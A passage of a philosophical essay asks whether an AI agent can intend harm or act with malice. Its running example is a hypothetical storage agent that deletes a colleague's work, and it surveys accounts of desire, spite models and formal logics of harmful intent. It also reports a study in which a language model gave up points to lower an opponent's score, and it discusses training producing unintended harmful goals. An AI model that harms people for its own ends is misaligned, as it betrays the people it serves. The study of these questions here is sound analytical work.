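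*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) measures intent in learned agents with an "intention quotient", which compares the probability of an outcome under the agent's policy with the lowest and highest probabilities the agent could have achieved. If the storage agent could make Ana's loss anything from impossible to certain and chooses a policy that makes it certain, its quotient is at the maximum. The quotient is the same in versions B and D, so one situation isn't enough to tell a side effect from an aim. It helps to vary the situation, for example by adding a second disk. The agent in version B would then leave the folder alone and its quotient would fall, while in version D it would stay high.

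### Agents without a model of the world

Most of these definitions assume that an agent can predict what its actions will do, but some artificial agents can't. In reinforcement learning, a program receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behavior to get more of them. A model-based agent also learns, or is given, a model of its environment that it can use to plan. A model-free agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards in which situations, and after training it looks up what to do.

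Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that such agents can still have intentions. They compare the agents' behavior to the fast, intuitive thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, as opposed to the slow, deliberate System 2. Much of what people do is fast and habitual, and we still call it intentional. For example, a driver who brakes at a red light while talking does so on purpose, without deliberating. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that the comparison has limits, because psychologists dispute whether humans have two such systems.

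Ashton and Franklin then apply a definition from the legal philosopher Antony Duff. On his account, someone intends a result if they want it, believe that their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The reward could serve as the want, and experience could provide something like the belief, because training made the agent more likely to choose whatever had led to the reward. Duff also proposes a test of failure, on which an agent intends an effect if it would consider the action a failure without that effect. Many learning agents estimate how much reward to expect, and Ashton and Franklin suggest that receiving less than expected could count as a kind of disappointment.

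Duff's second condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose that a model-free storage agent earned rewards in training whenever a rival of its team withdrew from a contest, and that deleting rivals' folders often preceded those rewards. In the office, it deletes Ana's folder. It does not expect her to lose her work, and it might delete the folder even if the organisers cancelled the contest, because its training never included a cancellation. Ashton and Franklin conclude that we may be able to call such an agent intentional only when we consider it together with its training environment.

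That may be enough for assigning responsibility, since the training explains why the agent harms people. It is less convincing for malice, which is supposed to be the agent's own attitude toward its victim. An agent that represents neither Ana nor her loss has no attitude toward either, even if it reliably ruins her work. By contrast, a human bully whose cruelty has become automatic still knows what his insults do if someone asks him.

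Ashton and Franklin also draw on the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who argues that habitual actions can be intentional. On his account, an agent need not be aware of an intention while acting on it, but the intention must be "consciously accessible", and the agent must have consciously formed a relevant intention at some point. An agent without experience could not meet these requirements if "consciously" refers to phenomenal consciousness, but a planning agent could if access consciousness is enough. A model-free agent would have difficulty meeting them on either reading, because it has no stored plan or prediction to consult.

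### Leaving experience out

None of the formal definitions mentions experience. Ashton's paper assumes that intent does not need a human brain, so it would be circular to cite his definitions as evidence that intention doesn't have to be felt. The counterfactual definitions are better evidence because they yield plausible verdicts on Louis and Bob using only beliefs, utilities and available actions. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also tested a closely related model against people's judgments of many moral dilemmas. Apparently, we can work out what someone intended without considering how it felt.

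However, the definitions assume that the agent has beliefs and utilities. Someone who thinks that only a feeling being can want anything could accept every row of the table and still deny that the number 5 in version D represents a desire. The definitions therefore support only the claim that if an agent can have beliefs and desires without experience, it does not seem to need experience to form intentions.

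The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker rejected even that claim. Don Berkich reconstructs her argument in *Machine Intentions*, an article in the American Philosophical Association's *Philosophy and Computers* (2018). On her account, to intend something is to think, with endorsement, a thought such as "I shall do this". Such thoughts require a first-person perspective, which no description can replace. For example, Oedipus can demand that someone find the killer of Laius without realising that he himself is the killer. According to Baker, machines cannot form intentions because they have only third-person information, and no amount of it entails a first-person thought.

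Berkich replies with Donald Davidson's account of intention. Under this account, someone acts with an intention if suitable attitudes and beliefs cause the action in the right way. The requirement "in the right way" excludes lucky accidents. For example, a man boards a plane for London, Ontario, thinking it is going to London, England, and reaches England only because a hijacker diverts the plane. His beliefs and wishes led him to board, but he arrived by chance. Davidson's account doesn't require the person to think "I shall".

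Baker could answer that the agent must still believe it will achieve its goal by its own action. Berkich accepts this but thinks the agent only needs to represent itself, as a robot does when it tracks its own position, and need not think of itself as "I". He adds that a caveman fleeing a sabre-toothed tiger would probably be eaten if he first had to endorse the thought "I shall climb this tree". Baker herself later accepted that a dog digging up a bone reasons from its own point of view without any concept of itself.

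Her original argument is also about self-consciousness, the ability to think of one's thoughts as one's own, rather than subjective experience. Even if the storage agent had to think "I shall delete Ana's folder" to intend to delete it, showing that the thought must feel like something would take a further argument.

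## Wanting harm for its own sake

In version D, the storage agent's program assigns a payoff of 5 to Ana's loss, but a number in a program is not obviously a desire. Whether it counts as one depends on what desires are, and some philosophers think only a being capable of pleasure can want anything.

The desire for harm in malice is intrinsic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) counts a desire as intrinsic if someone wants a thing at least partly for its own sake. A father may want his son to do well for the son's sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. Malice can be mixed in the same way. A clerk may want a rival's project to fail so that he can get the rival's job, but he may also want it to fail even if no job were on offer.

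### Three accounts of desire

Someone who wants tea will usually go and make some, and will enjoy the thought of it. When they get the tea, they also learn to do the same again. In *Desire*, Schroeder (2006) sorts the main accounts of desire by whether they treat action, pleasure or learning from reward as essential.

On the action account, wanting something means being disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. The belief matters because a woman who stutters is disposed to stutter but doesn't want to. The account may still be too broad. Dennis Stampe imagines a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double fault, and who is so nervous that he serves that way. Some philosophers therefore add that a desire must have the function of bringing about the outcome, and the player's nervous belief does not have that function.

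The agent in version D satisfies the action account if its ranking leads it to do whatever it predicts will destroy Ana's work. It also satisfies the stricter version if the ranking's function is to produce such plans. Neither version includes experience as a condition. The account is popular, but its popularity is weak support for it. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, call it the main "dogma" about desire, one that philosophers often assume and rarely defend in detail.

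The best-known counterexample is Warren Quinn's Radioman, who turns on every radio he sees. His state is only a disposition to turn radios on, with no further purpose such as hearing music or news. In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Declan Smithies argues that intrinsic desires always give a person some reason to act, that Radioman has no reason to turn on radios, and that he therefore doesn't want to. Smithies thinks the missing element is pleasure in the thought of a radio playing.

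Smithies concludes that to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when imagining it, or displeasure when imagining its absence. He ties desire to imagining rather than to the moment of fulfilment because some desires vanish when people learn what will happen. In one example, Charlotte wants to watch an obscure sport again, but only while she doesn't know whether she will get the chance.

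A machine without experience cannot satisfy this account. Smithies says that zombies have no desires. He thinks the same of "Vulcans", David Chalmers's name for imaginary conscious beings that never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion that is pleasant or unpleasant. So if Smithies is right, even a conscious storage agent could be malicious only if it could enjoy or dislike something.

The argument from Radioman is weakest when applied to malice. Its first premise implies that wanting to ruin Ana gives a person some reason to ruin her. Smithies can say that other reasons outweigh this one, but many people would deny that it is a reason at all. If they are right, a desire can exist without giving a reason to act on it, and Radioman may have a desire that is merely pointless.

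Smithies adapts a better case from David Lewis, about a man whose reactions are the reverse of normal. A flame hurts this man as much as anyone, but the pain makes him keep his hand in the fire. He seems to want the pain to stop even though he acts to prolong it. Similarly, we might hesitate to call someone malicious if the thought of Ana's loss distressed him but a fault in his brain made him try to bring it about. These cases suggest that feelings can count for more than actions when the two conflict, but an agent that feels nothing has no such conflict.

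Schroeder defends the account based on reward, on which a creature wants something if its representations of that thing drive a certain kind of learning. A reward is whatever triggers this learning, and it need not be pleasant. Pober explains in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (2024) that a reward system continually estimates how much reward to expect and registers how much it has received. If the estimate is 3 and the reward is 5, the system sends a learning signal of +2, which makes the behaviour that led to the reward more likely in future. A reward below the estimate makes that behaviour less likely. According to Schroeder, a circuit that uses dopamine does this in humans and other mammals.

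This account separates desire from action and pleasure, so a creature that could neither move nor feel could still want sunny days. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that this is hard to accept. There is better evidence for separating reward from pleasure. Rats without a working reward system still seem to enjoy sweet tastes, so the system's activity is probably not pleasure itself.

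A machine that learns from rewards could meet Schroeder's condition without any experience, if it represents what it finds rewarding. A machine that has stopped learning is a harder case. Schroeder allows desires to be dormant, because a desire is a way the reward system is organised, and that organisation can persist while the desire is inactive. But if the developers removed the learning mechanism before they installed the storage agent, no such organisation remains. The agent in version D would then pursue Ana's loss without wanting it, which seems strange.

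### Ill will without hatred

Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* builds a theory of moral character on the reward account. Good will consists of intrinsic desires for the right ends, and ill will is an intrinsic desire for the bad. In this theory, desire doesn't require an urge to act or a feeling, so someone can have ill will without feeling hatred or pleasure. Of the existing theories, this one comes closest to describing malice without requiring a feeling.

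Good will also depends on how a person thinks of their goal. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates this with Huckleberry Finn, who protects Jim from slave-catchers although he believes that Jim is somebody's property. Huck shows good will if he wants everyone to be treated with respect, but not if he merely wants never to turn in a friend, since a friend might be planning something dreadful. If ill will works the same way, the storage agent has ill will towards Ana only if it wants her loss as something bad for her. An agent that merely wanted every folder beginning with "A" to be empty would have no ill will towards her.

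Arpaly and Schroeder distinguish ill will from moral indifference, though they think either is enough to make someone blameworthy. Their notion of ill will is broader than malice in one respect, because it includes wanting something bad, such as an injustice, without wanting any particular person to suffer.

The reviewer's main objection concerns addiction. Addictive drugs stimulate the dopamine system artificially, so the desire for them can keep growing even when they bring little pleasure. The theory therefore seems to imply that an addict who leaves her children in a freezing car to take cocaine has priorities as terrible as those of a parent who leaves them there to watch football. Most people judge the addict less harshly. Arpaly and Schroeder reply that her desire is weaker than her behaviour suggests, because habit drives much of what she does and her cravings are out of proportion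 to what she wants. The reviewer is unconvinced and asks whether cruelty becomes more excusable when it is habitual.

Arpaly and Schroeder identify desire with what the reward system treats as a reward when it arrives. Pober thinks they should instead identify it with what the system predicts will be rewarding. He imagines Marge, who has never eaten frog legs and finds the thought disgusting, but loves them when she tries them to please her host. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory seems to imply that she wanted frog legs all along.

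Pober's revision handles malice better than the original theory. A man who torments his neighbour every week because he expects it to be rewarding, but never gets anything out of it, is surely malicious. Yet the original theory implies that he has no intrinsic desire to hurt the neighbour. The revision also helps with machines that have stopped learning, since an agent can keep its estimates of what will be rewarding after it stops updating them.

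The reviewer also objects that all desires may need dopamine to produce action even if some are not located in the dopamine system. Some might come from judgments about what would be best. If so, the reward account describes one kind of desire, and a machine without a reward system could still have another kind.

### Taking away every other benefit

Versions C and D can look identical from outside, because in both the agent sets out to destroy Ana's work. An engineer could tell them apart in three steps:

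1. List everything the agent could gain from her loss apart from the loss itself.
2. Guarantee the agent all of those gains, whatever it does.
3. Offer it two options that differ only in whether Ana loses her work.

In version C, her withdrawal from the contest is still worth 10 and her loss −2. Once the organisers have guaranteed her withdrawal, deleting the folder is worth 8 and leaving it alone is worth 10, so the agent leaves it alone. In version D, her loss is worth 5 and nothing else is at stake, so the agent still deletes the folder. This test guarantees everything except the harm, whereas Ward and colleagues test for intention by guaranteeing the harm and checking whether the agent still acts.

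An agent that has deleted rivals' folders a thousand times to win contests may delete the next one out of habit, even when it has nothing to win, and this would produce a false result. The engineer should therefore block the usual method and see whether the agent finds another. An agent that wants Ana to lose her work will look for the backup tapes to erase them too, while one acting from habit will stop.

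The list of possible gains in the first step could also be incomplete. A person who seems to want only another's misery may be after the pleasure of comparison that Hume described, and an agent may care about its rank. Nobody can prove that such a list is complete, so passing the test is strong but never conclusive evidence of an intrinsic desire.

Version E poses a different problem because the agent wants people who obstruct it to be punished for doing so. Ana's loss is an instance of that punishment and not a means to it, just as holding one's tongue is an instance of being civil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a desire for such an instance a "realizer" desire. No engineer can guarantee that Ana is punished while leaving her unharmed, so a vengeful agent passes the test. To distinguish it from the agent in version D, the engineer could show it that someone else cut the quota.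 The vengeful agent would then lose interest in Ana or turn on the real culprit.

### What the harm is worth to the agent

Economists measure spite by how much people will give up to make others worse off. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, assumes that players value their own income plus some multiple of their opponent's. In its simplest form, the formula is

value = own payoff + w × the other person's payoff.

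The weight w is positive for an altruist, zero for someone indifferent to the other person, and negative for someone spiteful. Suppose the storage agent can give up 1 to make Ana lose 3, and its weight is −0.5. The value of doing so is −1 + (−0.5 × −3) = −1 + 1.5 = +0.5, so the agent does it, and it would give up as much as 1.5. With a weight of −0.2, the value would be −1 + 0.6 = −0.4, and the agent would not harm her.

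Levine estimated the weights partly from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Turning down 2 out of 10 costs the second player 2 and the first player 8, so under this simple formula anyone with a weight below −0.25 should refuse. In Levine's full model, the weight also depends on how altruistic or spiteful the player thinks the opponent is, so it can represent a grudge as well as a standing dislike.

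Something similar happened in a game reproduced in *neuralFOMO* (2025), a study of envy-like preferences in language models. Qwen-3-30B began by cooperating, but after its opponent made an aggressive move, it gave up four points to lower the opponent's score. Judged by points alone, the weight it gave the opponent's score had become negative. But *neuralFOMO* interprets the move as a bid for relative position, a further benefit of the kind the removal test is meant to take away. To find out whether the model wanted the opponent's loss for its own sake, someone would have to offer it the same choice when the choice could not change its relative position.

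The formula also helps to distinguish spite from envy. Some economists assume that people dislike having less than others and, to some extent, dislike having more. *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility* (2025) equates the first dislike with envy and the second with guilt. An agent with these preferences would stop harming Ana once she was no better off than it was, while an agent with a fixed negative weight would continue.

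A negative weight does not capture every kind of spite, however. *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (2025) studies bidders who maximise their own payoff first and hurt others only when doing so does not lower that payoff. Suppose two bidders compete in an auction where the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. A spiteful bidder who values the item at 40 and knows that the rival will bid 100 can bid 90. The spiteful bidder loses and pays nothing, as with an honest bid of 40, but the rival pays 90 instead of 40. Such a bidder would never give up even 1 to make Ana lose 3, but would choose her loss if their own payoff were the same either way.

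The formula can also count too much as malice. With a weight of −0.5, the agent gains as much from withholding an unexpected bonus of 3 from Ana as from taking 3 that she already has. Anyone using the formula to define malice must therefore add an account of harm that distinguishes withholding a benefit from taking something away.

### Training rewards and the desires of language models

The payoffs in these formulas describe what an agent values, not the rewards that developers use to train it. During training, an algorithm strengthens whatever processes in the program tended to come before high rewards. Different goals can produce the same behaviour in training and so earn the same reward. The CoinRun agents that ignored the coin had been rewarded for reaching it, but had learned to run to the end of the level.

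Suppose the developers rewarded the storage agent whenever its team won a contest, and the team usually won after a rival lost some work. The same reward might lead the agent to want its team to win, or rivals to lose their work, or the reward signal itself. Only wanting rivals to lose their work would be malice, so an agent could become malicious even though nobody rewarded it for malice. Developers who did reward an agent for hurting people might produce one that wanted only the developers' approval.

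A further question is whether language models want anything. They learn mainly by predicting text, and developers then adjust them with further training. *AI Wellbeing* argued that language agents can have desires on most accounts of desire. The philosopher Patrick Butlin doubts that language models are even agents in a substantial sense, because they produce their outputs by sampling from a statistical model of human language, which looks nothing like pursuing a goal. Neither side insists that a desire must be conscious. According to course slides from Sorbonne Université, they disagree about how rich a functional role a state must have to count as a desire.

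*Desire homuncularism* also presents the problem as one of how rich a system's goals are. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, had a complex model of the game, but its goal of winning was about as simple as a thermostat's. The same may be true of language models, which the philosopher Keith Frankish calls "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning they represent a great deal but want little or nothing. If so, a model could describe Ana's ruin in detail and not care whether it happened.

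*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gives some experimental support to these doubts. It consistently found, across a range of recent models, that the preferences they showed did not act as incentives. The study left out the latest frontier models because of the cost, and it acknowledges that goal-like behaviour could appear in other settings. A comparison with humans would also be useful. *Do LLMs have desires*, a forum post, covers a related experiment, and its author agreed that such a comparison would help. Even so, the finding shows why a questionnaire cannot reveal malice. If a model's answers showed a preference for Ana to fail, but it acted no differently when it could make her fail, it would not satisfy the action account.

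Some philosophers hold that only some desires are genuine, and that compulsions like Radioman's are not. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* finds that several ways of making this distinction fit poorly with intuitions about cases. It proposes two others, both of which suggest that an AI system that can have desires can have genuine ones. If that is right, we can't accept that the storage agent has a desire and then dismiss that desire as not genuine.

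### Relish and hatred

Someone could accept all of this and still deny that the agent in version D is malicious. Malicious people relish the harm they do or hate the person they do it to. On this view, an agent that does neither has no ill will toward Ana, even if it ranks her loss above everything else.

Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, distinguishes behavioural desire, which is being motivated to bring something about, from attitudinal desire, which involves finding it attractive or looking forward to it. For example, when George H. W. Bush agreed to his opponents' demands in order to reduce the deficit, he said he hadn't wanted to. He had a behavioural desire to agree but no attitudinal one. Mogensen thinks an attitudinal desire involves a positive emotion or similar state, or at least a disposition to have one. The critic can use this distinction to argue that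 malice needs an attitudinal desire for harm and that the agent in version D has only a behavioural one.

Cold malice in humans is a reason to doubt this. Imagine a man who spends ten years ruining a former business partner, methodically, at great expense and without excitement. When the partner goes bankrupt, the man feels nothing and starts trying to destroy the partner's pension. Most of us would call him malicious, and perhaps find him more frightening than someone who gloated. *Deadly Vices*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, defines malice as "the desire to cause another pain just for its own sake", and this definition fits him without modification.

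Smithies would find this man difficult to explain. He says that a person who does his duty without any pleasure in the thought of it acts on a belief about what is right and has no desire to do it. But the cold man doesn't believe that ruining his partner is right. The remaining possibility is that he acts from compulsion, like Radioman. But Radioman's state consists only of a disposition to turn on radios, while the cold man's aim has for years shaped what he notices, remembers and plans.

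A critic can reply that the man is still disposed to feel pleasure but something blocks the feeling. Smithies describes a depressed woman who asks a bartender to leave a game on although she is too numb to enjoy it. He says she is still disposed to enjoy it, but her depression masks the disposition. The same might be true of some cold tormentors, but it is less plausible for people who want something while expecting no pleasure from it, as some addicts do. In Kent Berridge's experiments, rats with raised dopamine ran faster to sugary food but showed no more sign of enjoying it. Smithies answers that motivation of this kind isn't desire. He can say that about the rats, but saying it about the cold man would mean denying that the man wants his partner ruined.

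Hatred is more than a momentary feeling, and much of it can be described functionally. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska analyses caring about someone as a cluster of tendencies: acting for the person's good, attending to how they are doing, and feeling fear or relief as things go badly or well for them. Hatred could be the opposite cluster. An agent that hated someone in this way would keep track of that person's projects, treat their successes as setbacks, and revise its plans whenever the person recovered. An agent without experience could have all of these tendencies, except the fear and relief if those must be felt.

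Some philosophers think that even pleasure can be described functionally. Chris Heathwood holds that to be pleased about something is to want it while believing that it is so. On this view, the agent in version D is pleased once it believes that Ana has lost her work. Smithies objects that the depressed woman wants the game to continue and knows that it is continuing, but feels no pleasure. *Pleasure and Desire*, an article on the Brains blog, rejects Heathwood's kind of analysis and explains pleasure by its role in making decisions and learning what is valuable. Kinakin (2026), in *Why representationalists can't be desire theorists (and vice versa)*, argues that accounts on which pleasure represents something are incompatible with accounts that explain it through desire. If so, a defender of unfelt relish has to choose between them.

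There is also some evidence of unfelt emotion in humans. Berridge and Piotr Winkielman flashed happy, neutral or angry faces at volunteers too briefly for them to notice, then offered them a lemon-lime drink. The volunteers reported no change in how they felt, but the faces affected how much the thirsty ones poured and drank. Mogensen takes this as a sign that emotional states can occur without consciousness. He acknowledges that the volunteers may have had feelings too faint or brief to notice.

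A program might be unable to have even unfelt emotions. On many theories, emotion involves registering changes in one's own body, such as a racing heart. Mogensen points out that language models have no body to monitor, though he wonders whether these theories describe only how emotion works in animals.

The cold man, the addicts and Berridge's volunteers all have experiences, even if they lack the relevant one. Their cases are good evidence that a person can be malicious without enjoying it at the time, but they don't show that a being that had never enjoyed or disliked anything could relish Ana's loss. Smithies would say it couldn't, because he thinks no functional description captures pleasure. This dispute needs to be settled only if malice requires relish or hatred, rather than just a desire for harm.

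## Definitions of evil and harmful intent in formal logic

The logician Selmer Bringsjord has defined an evil person without mentioning hatred or relish. He and his colleagues at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute have also developed a logic for beliefs, desires and intentions. Their work contains most of the parts of a logicist definition of malice, but they have not combined these parts into one.

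### An evil person and the character E

Scientific American's *Are You Evil?* reports Bringsjord's working definition. Someone is evil if:

- they planned a morally wrong action with no prompting from others
- they tried to carry out the plan in the hope of causing considerable harm to others
- their reasons, if they were willing to analyse them, would either prove incoherent or show that they knew the action was wrong and regarded the harm as good.

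Bringsjord's definition of evil doesn't require the agent's plan to succeed. Bringsjord drew mainly on *People of the Lie*, a 1983 book by the psychiatrist M. Scott Peck, and also on earlier definitions by Feinberg and others. The only word in the definition that might refer to feeling is "hope", and hoping for harm may amount to no more than wanting it and thinking it possible.

Suppose the folder held ten years of Ana's work, so that losing it would do her considerable harm. In version D, where the storage agent ranks her loss above her success, the agent plans the loss and tries to bring it about. It is less clear whether anyone prompted it. If the developers built in the ranking, a critic could call that prompting, but humans don't choose their most basic desires either. The last condition, having coherent reasons, is harder to meet because it requires the agent to know that the deletion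 is wrong. A toddler with no moral concepts can still want to hurt someone, so this condition makes the definition too narrow for malice.

In 2005, Bringsjord's team built a character called E to fit this definition. The first version only answered questions. The team later gave E the body of a young man, put it in a virtual world and scripted an interview with it. The interview used a case from Peck's book, in which parents gave their son the gun that his older brother had used to kill himself. The researchers programmed E to believe that it had given the boy the gun, and then asked it why. E argued that the boy wanted a gun and E had one, so E gave it to him.

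The answer is disturbing because it leaves out the brother's death. But it is not obviously incoherent and does not present the boy's suffering as good, so it is hard to tell whether E's reasons meet the third condition. Because the researchers wrote E's beliefs themselves, the interview shows that someone can build a character to fit the definition, but not how to apply the definition to an agent that nobody scripted.

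### A logic with operators for mental states

For more general problems, the group uses the deontic cognitive event calculus. "Deontic" means concerned with obligation. An event calculus is a logic for tracking how events change the facts. For example, deleting the folder makes it true that Ana's work is lost, and this stays true until some other event, such as restoring a backup, changes it. The group's calculus adds operators for mental states and obligations:

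| Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|
| B(a, t, φ) | At time t, agent a believes that φ |
| K(a, t, φ) | At time t, agent a knows that φ |
| D(a, t, φ) | At time t, agent a wants φ to be the case |
| I(a, t, φ) | At time t, agent a intends that φ |
| O(a, t, φ, ψ) | At time t, if φ is the case, agent a ought to bring about ψ |

Further operators cover perceiving, communicating and common knowledge.

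First-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", can't handle such operators safely. *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems* (Peveler, Govindarajulu and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent who knows that a team's manager is its most responsible member. Moe is that member, but the agent doesn't know that Moe is the manager. First-order logic lets us swap two names for the same person, so we can prove that the agent does know this, a contradiction. The same mistake could lead us to attribute malice wrongly. If the storage agent clears a folder named "temp" without knowing that it holds Ana's work, swapping "temp" for "the folder that holds Ana's work" would let us prove that the agent knowingly destroyed her work.

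*Learning Ex Nihilo* (Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, 2019) calls a logic of this kind a cognitive calculus. It has operators for mental states and at least one inference rule that uses them. Its formulas generally get their meaning from the proofs in which they can appear. In the deontic cognitive event calculus, for instance, we can infer that an agent knows what it perceives, that it believes what it knows, and that whatever it knows is true.

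Under another rule, an agent that has an obligation in some situation intends to fulfil it if it believes both that it is in that situation and that it has the obligation. This describes a dutiful agent, but Bringsjord's evil person may know that an action is wrong and do it anyway. Anyone using the calculus to model evil would therefore have to drop or weaken this rule.

*On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) describes the group's theorem prover, ShadowProver, which looks for proofs in two alternating steps. It first replaces each formula about a mental state with a single symbol and gives the result to an ordinary first-order prover. The replacement prevents that prover from swapping names inside someone's beliefs. If this step fails, ShadowProver uses the rules for mental states to add new formulas and tries again. It stops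 when it finds a proof or has nothing left to add.

In one example, John believes that he is happy and believes that he is smiling, and the prover has to show that he believes he is both happy and smiling. At first, the prover treats the two beliefs and the statement to be proved as three unrelated symbols, so it fails. It then reasons within John's beliefs, combines the two, and finds the proof.

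### Harm as an aim and harm as a means

In their version of the doctrine of double effect, the principle for actions with both good and bad effects, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give each effect a number, positive if it is good and negative if it is bad, and allow an action only if:

- the action is not forbidden
- its total value exceeds a set threshold
- the agent intends at least one good effect
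- the agent does not intend any bad effect
- no bad effect is a means to a good one.

The informal version also requires that the agent would rather not have to act at all. The formal version omits this condition because it requires difficult reasoning about what would have happened otherwise.

Let Γ be the set of formulas describing the agent and its situation. The clause about intention requires that, for every bad effect f of the action and every later time y it considers,

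Γ ⊬ I(a, t, f holds at y).

The crossed-out symbol means that we cannot prove the formula from Γ. An agent breaks the clause if we can prove it for at least one bad effect. This gives a definition of harmful intent:

HarmfulIntent(a, α, t) = action α brings about some effect f, f has a negative value, and I(a, t, f holds later).

Behaviour alone can't establish harmful intent. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both cars have the same options, assign the same values to outcomes, and hit the dog. But one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can, so only the other complies with the doctrine of double effect.

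The clause about means needs a test for when one effect is a means to another. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord delete from Γ every formula that mentions an object involved in the first effect. If the second effect then fails to occur, the first was a means to it. They tested this on two trolley problems, each with two people in danger. In one, someone can divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill a third person. Without that person, the diversion would still save the two, so the death is a side effect. In the other, someone can push the third person in front of the trolley to stop it. Without that person, nothing would stop the trolley, so the harm is a means to saving the two.

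Pushing the person failed only the clause about means. It passed the clause about intention because the prover derived only the intention to save the two, which followed from the agent's duty to save them. The calculus has no rule that extends an intention from an end to the means, whereas definitions based on causal models treat harm used as a means as intended. Our formula for harmful intent therefore covers version D but not version C, where the agent destroys Ana's work to make her withdraw from a contest. To cover version C, we need to add that an agent also has harmful intent if a bad effect is a means to something the agent intends.

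The test for means can go wrong in version B, where the agent deletes the folder to free disk space. If we write Ana's loss as "the folder is gone", the test removes every formula that mentions the folder, including the one that links deleting it to freeing space. The free space then no longer follows from the remaining formulas, so the test wrongly treats her loss as a means to it. If we use a separate name for the work stored in the folder, the formula about disk space survives and the test correctly treats the loss as a side effect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their definition is imperfect and becomes unintuitive when two effects involve the same objects.

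Govindarajulu and colleagues summarise a later version of the doctrine that allows an agent to use harm as a means if the agent knows that only it will suffer. Without this exception, the doctrine would forbid self-sacrifice. A definition of malice needs a similar exception, since malice is directed at someone else.

### A proof about Ana's folder

We can now prove that the agent in version D has harmful intent. Let s be the storage agent and "lost" the fact that Ana's work is gone. We start with four premises:

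1. D(s, now, lost holds later). The agent wants Ana's work to be gone.
2. K(s, now, deleting brings about lost). The agent knows that deleting the folder will do this.
3. If 1 and 2 are true, then I(s, now, lost holds later). The agent intends what it wants and knows how to bring about.
4. The value of lost is −1. The loss is bad.

The proof takes three more lines:

5. I(s, now, lost holds later), from 1, 2 and 3.
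6. Deleting brings about lost, from 2, because whatever an agent knows is true.
7. HarmfulIntent(s, delete, now), from 4, 5 and 6.

ShadowProver would not finish the proof on its first attempt. It could derive line 5 by treating premises 1 and 2 as single symbols, but it could not derive line 6 from a symbol. It would then apply the rule about knowledge to add line 6 and complete the proof.

We added the third premise because the 2017 calculus has no rule for deriving an intention from a desire. The premise would need an exception for agents with conflicting desires. The group has used a similar principle in a robot called Cogito. *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*, by Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues, describes how Cogito sees a red mark on its forehead in a mirror. If Cogito intends the mark to be gone and knows that wiping its forehead will remove it, it intends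 to wipe its forehead.

In version B, the agent wants to free space rather than to make Ana lose her work. With the premises adjusted to match, we can prove that it intends to free space and knows that she will lose her work, but not that it intends her loss. This is the right result, because the calculus lets us infer that an agent knows whatever follows from what it knows, but has no such rule for intentions.

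### Knowing and reckless wrongdoing

Other logicians have formalised the law's categories of mens rea (guilty mind). Broersen's *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'* (2009; journal publication 2011) uses a logic of "seeing to it that". Roughly, an agent sees to it that something happens if its choice guarantees that result, whatever anyone else does. The agent does this knowingly if it knows that its choice guarantees the result.

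Suppose the agent has a duty to make sure that Ana's work survives. Broersen's categories differ in what counts as a violation:

| Category | The agent violates its duty if |
|---|---|
| Strict liability | it does not see to it that the work survives |
| Recklessness | it does not knowingly see to it that the work survives |
| Knowledge | it knowingly sees to it that the work is lost |

The condition for recklessness seems too broad. An agent that is unaware that its program is faulty, as in version A, does not knowingly protect Ana's work, so it would count as reckless. Broersen also describes an intermediate category, in which the agent knows it is not ensuring that the work survives. This category is closer to the test in *Cunningham*, which requires the defendant to have foreseen the risk.

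Broersen leaves out the most serious category, acting purposefully, which he links to an agent's "malicious goal". His logic has no operators for goals or intentions, so it can't distinguish version B from version D. In both, the agent knowingly sees to it that the work is lost. *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) later added operators for belief and intention.

Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, offers simpler formulas for agents that store what they know explicitly. An agent x is dishonest if

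says(x, p) and knows(x, not p).

Likewise, x knowingly violates a norm if

does(x, a) and knows(x, not may(x, a)),

where "may" means that the norms stored in the agent permit the action. An agent that breaks a norm without having stored the prohibition violates it unknowingly. "Knows" here means only that the agent's knowledge base represents something as known, so an agent can "know" things that are false. If it says that the Earth is flat, we have to look at its knowledge base to find out whether it is being dishonest or is just wrong.

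These formulas describe what an agent knows but not what it wants. An actor who speaks a false line on stage is dishonest by the first formula, because it doesn't require an intention to deceive. The second wouldn't apply to the agent in version D if the agent's norms allowed it to delete any folder, however much it wanted to ruin Ana.

No one seems to have published a definition of malice itself in a formal logic. The publication list of Bringsjord's RAIR Lab for 2016 to 2022 has no title about malice or evil. *Godseed* (2014), a paper on the design of general AI, uses "malice" rather than "evil" because "malice" has a firmer basis in law. But the paper is about designing an agent without some of the common motives for malevolent acts.

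### The structure of consciousness without the feeling

In the paper on self-conscious robots, Bringsjord holds that a mere machine cannot have phenomenal consciousness, and he calls computers and robots "zombies". He still thinks engineers can build the logical structure of a conscious mind and test for it. Peveler and colleagues call this structure "cognitive consciousness", which consists only of the logical and mathematical form of thought at the human level or above, as it unfolds over time. The group published a first set of axioms for it in 2018 and later proposed a way to measure it.

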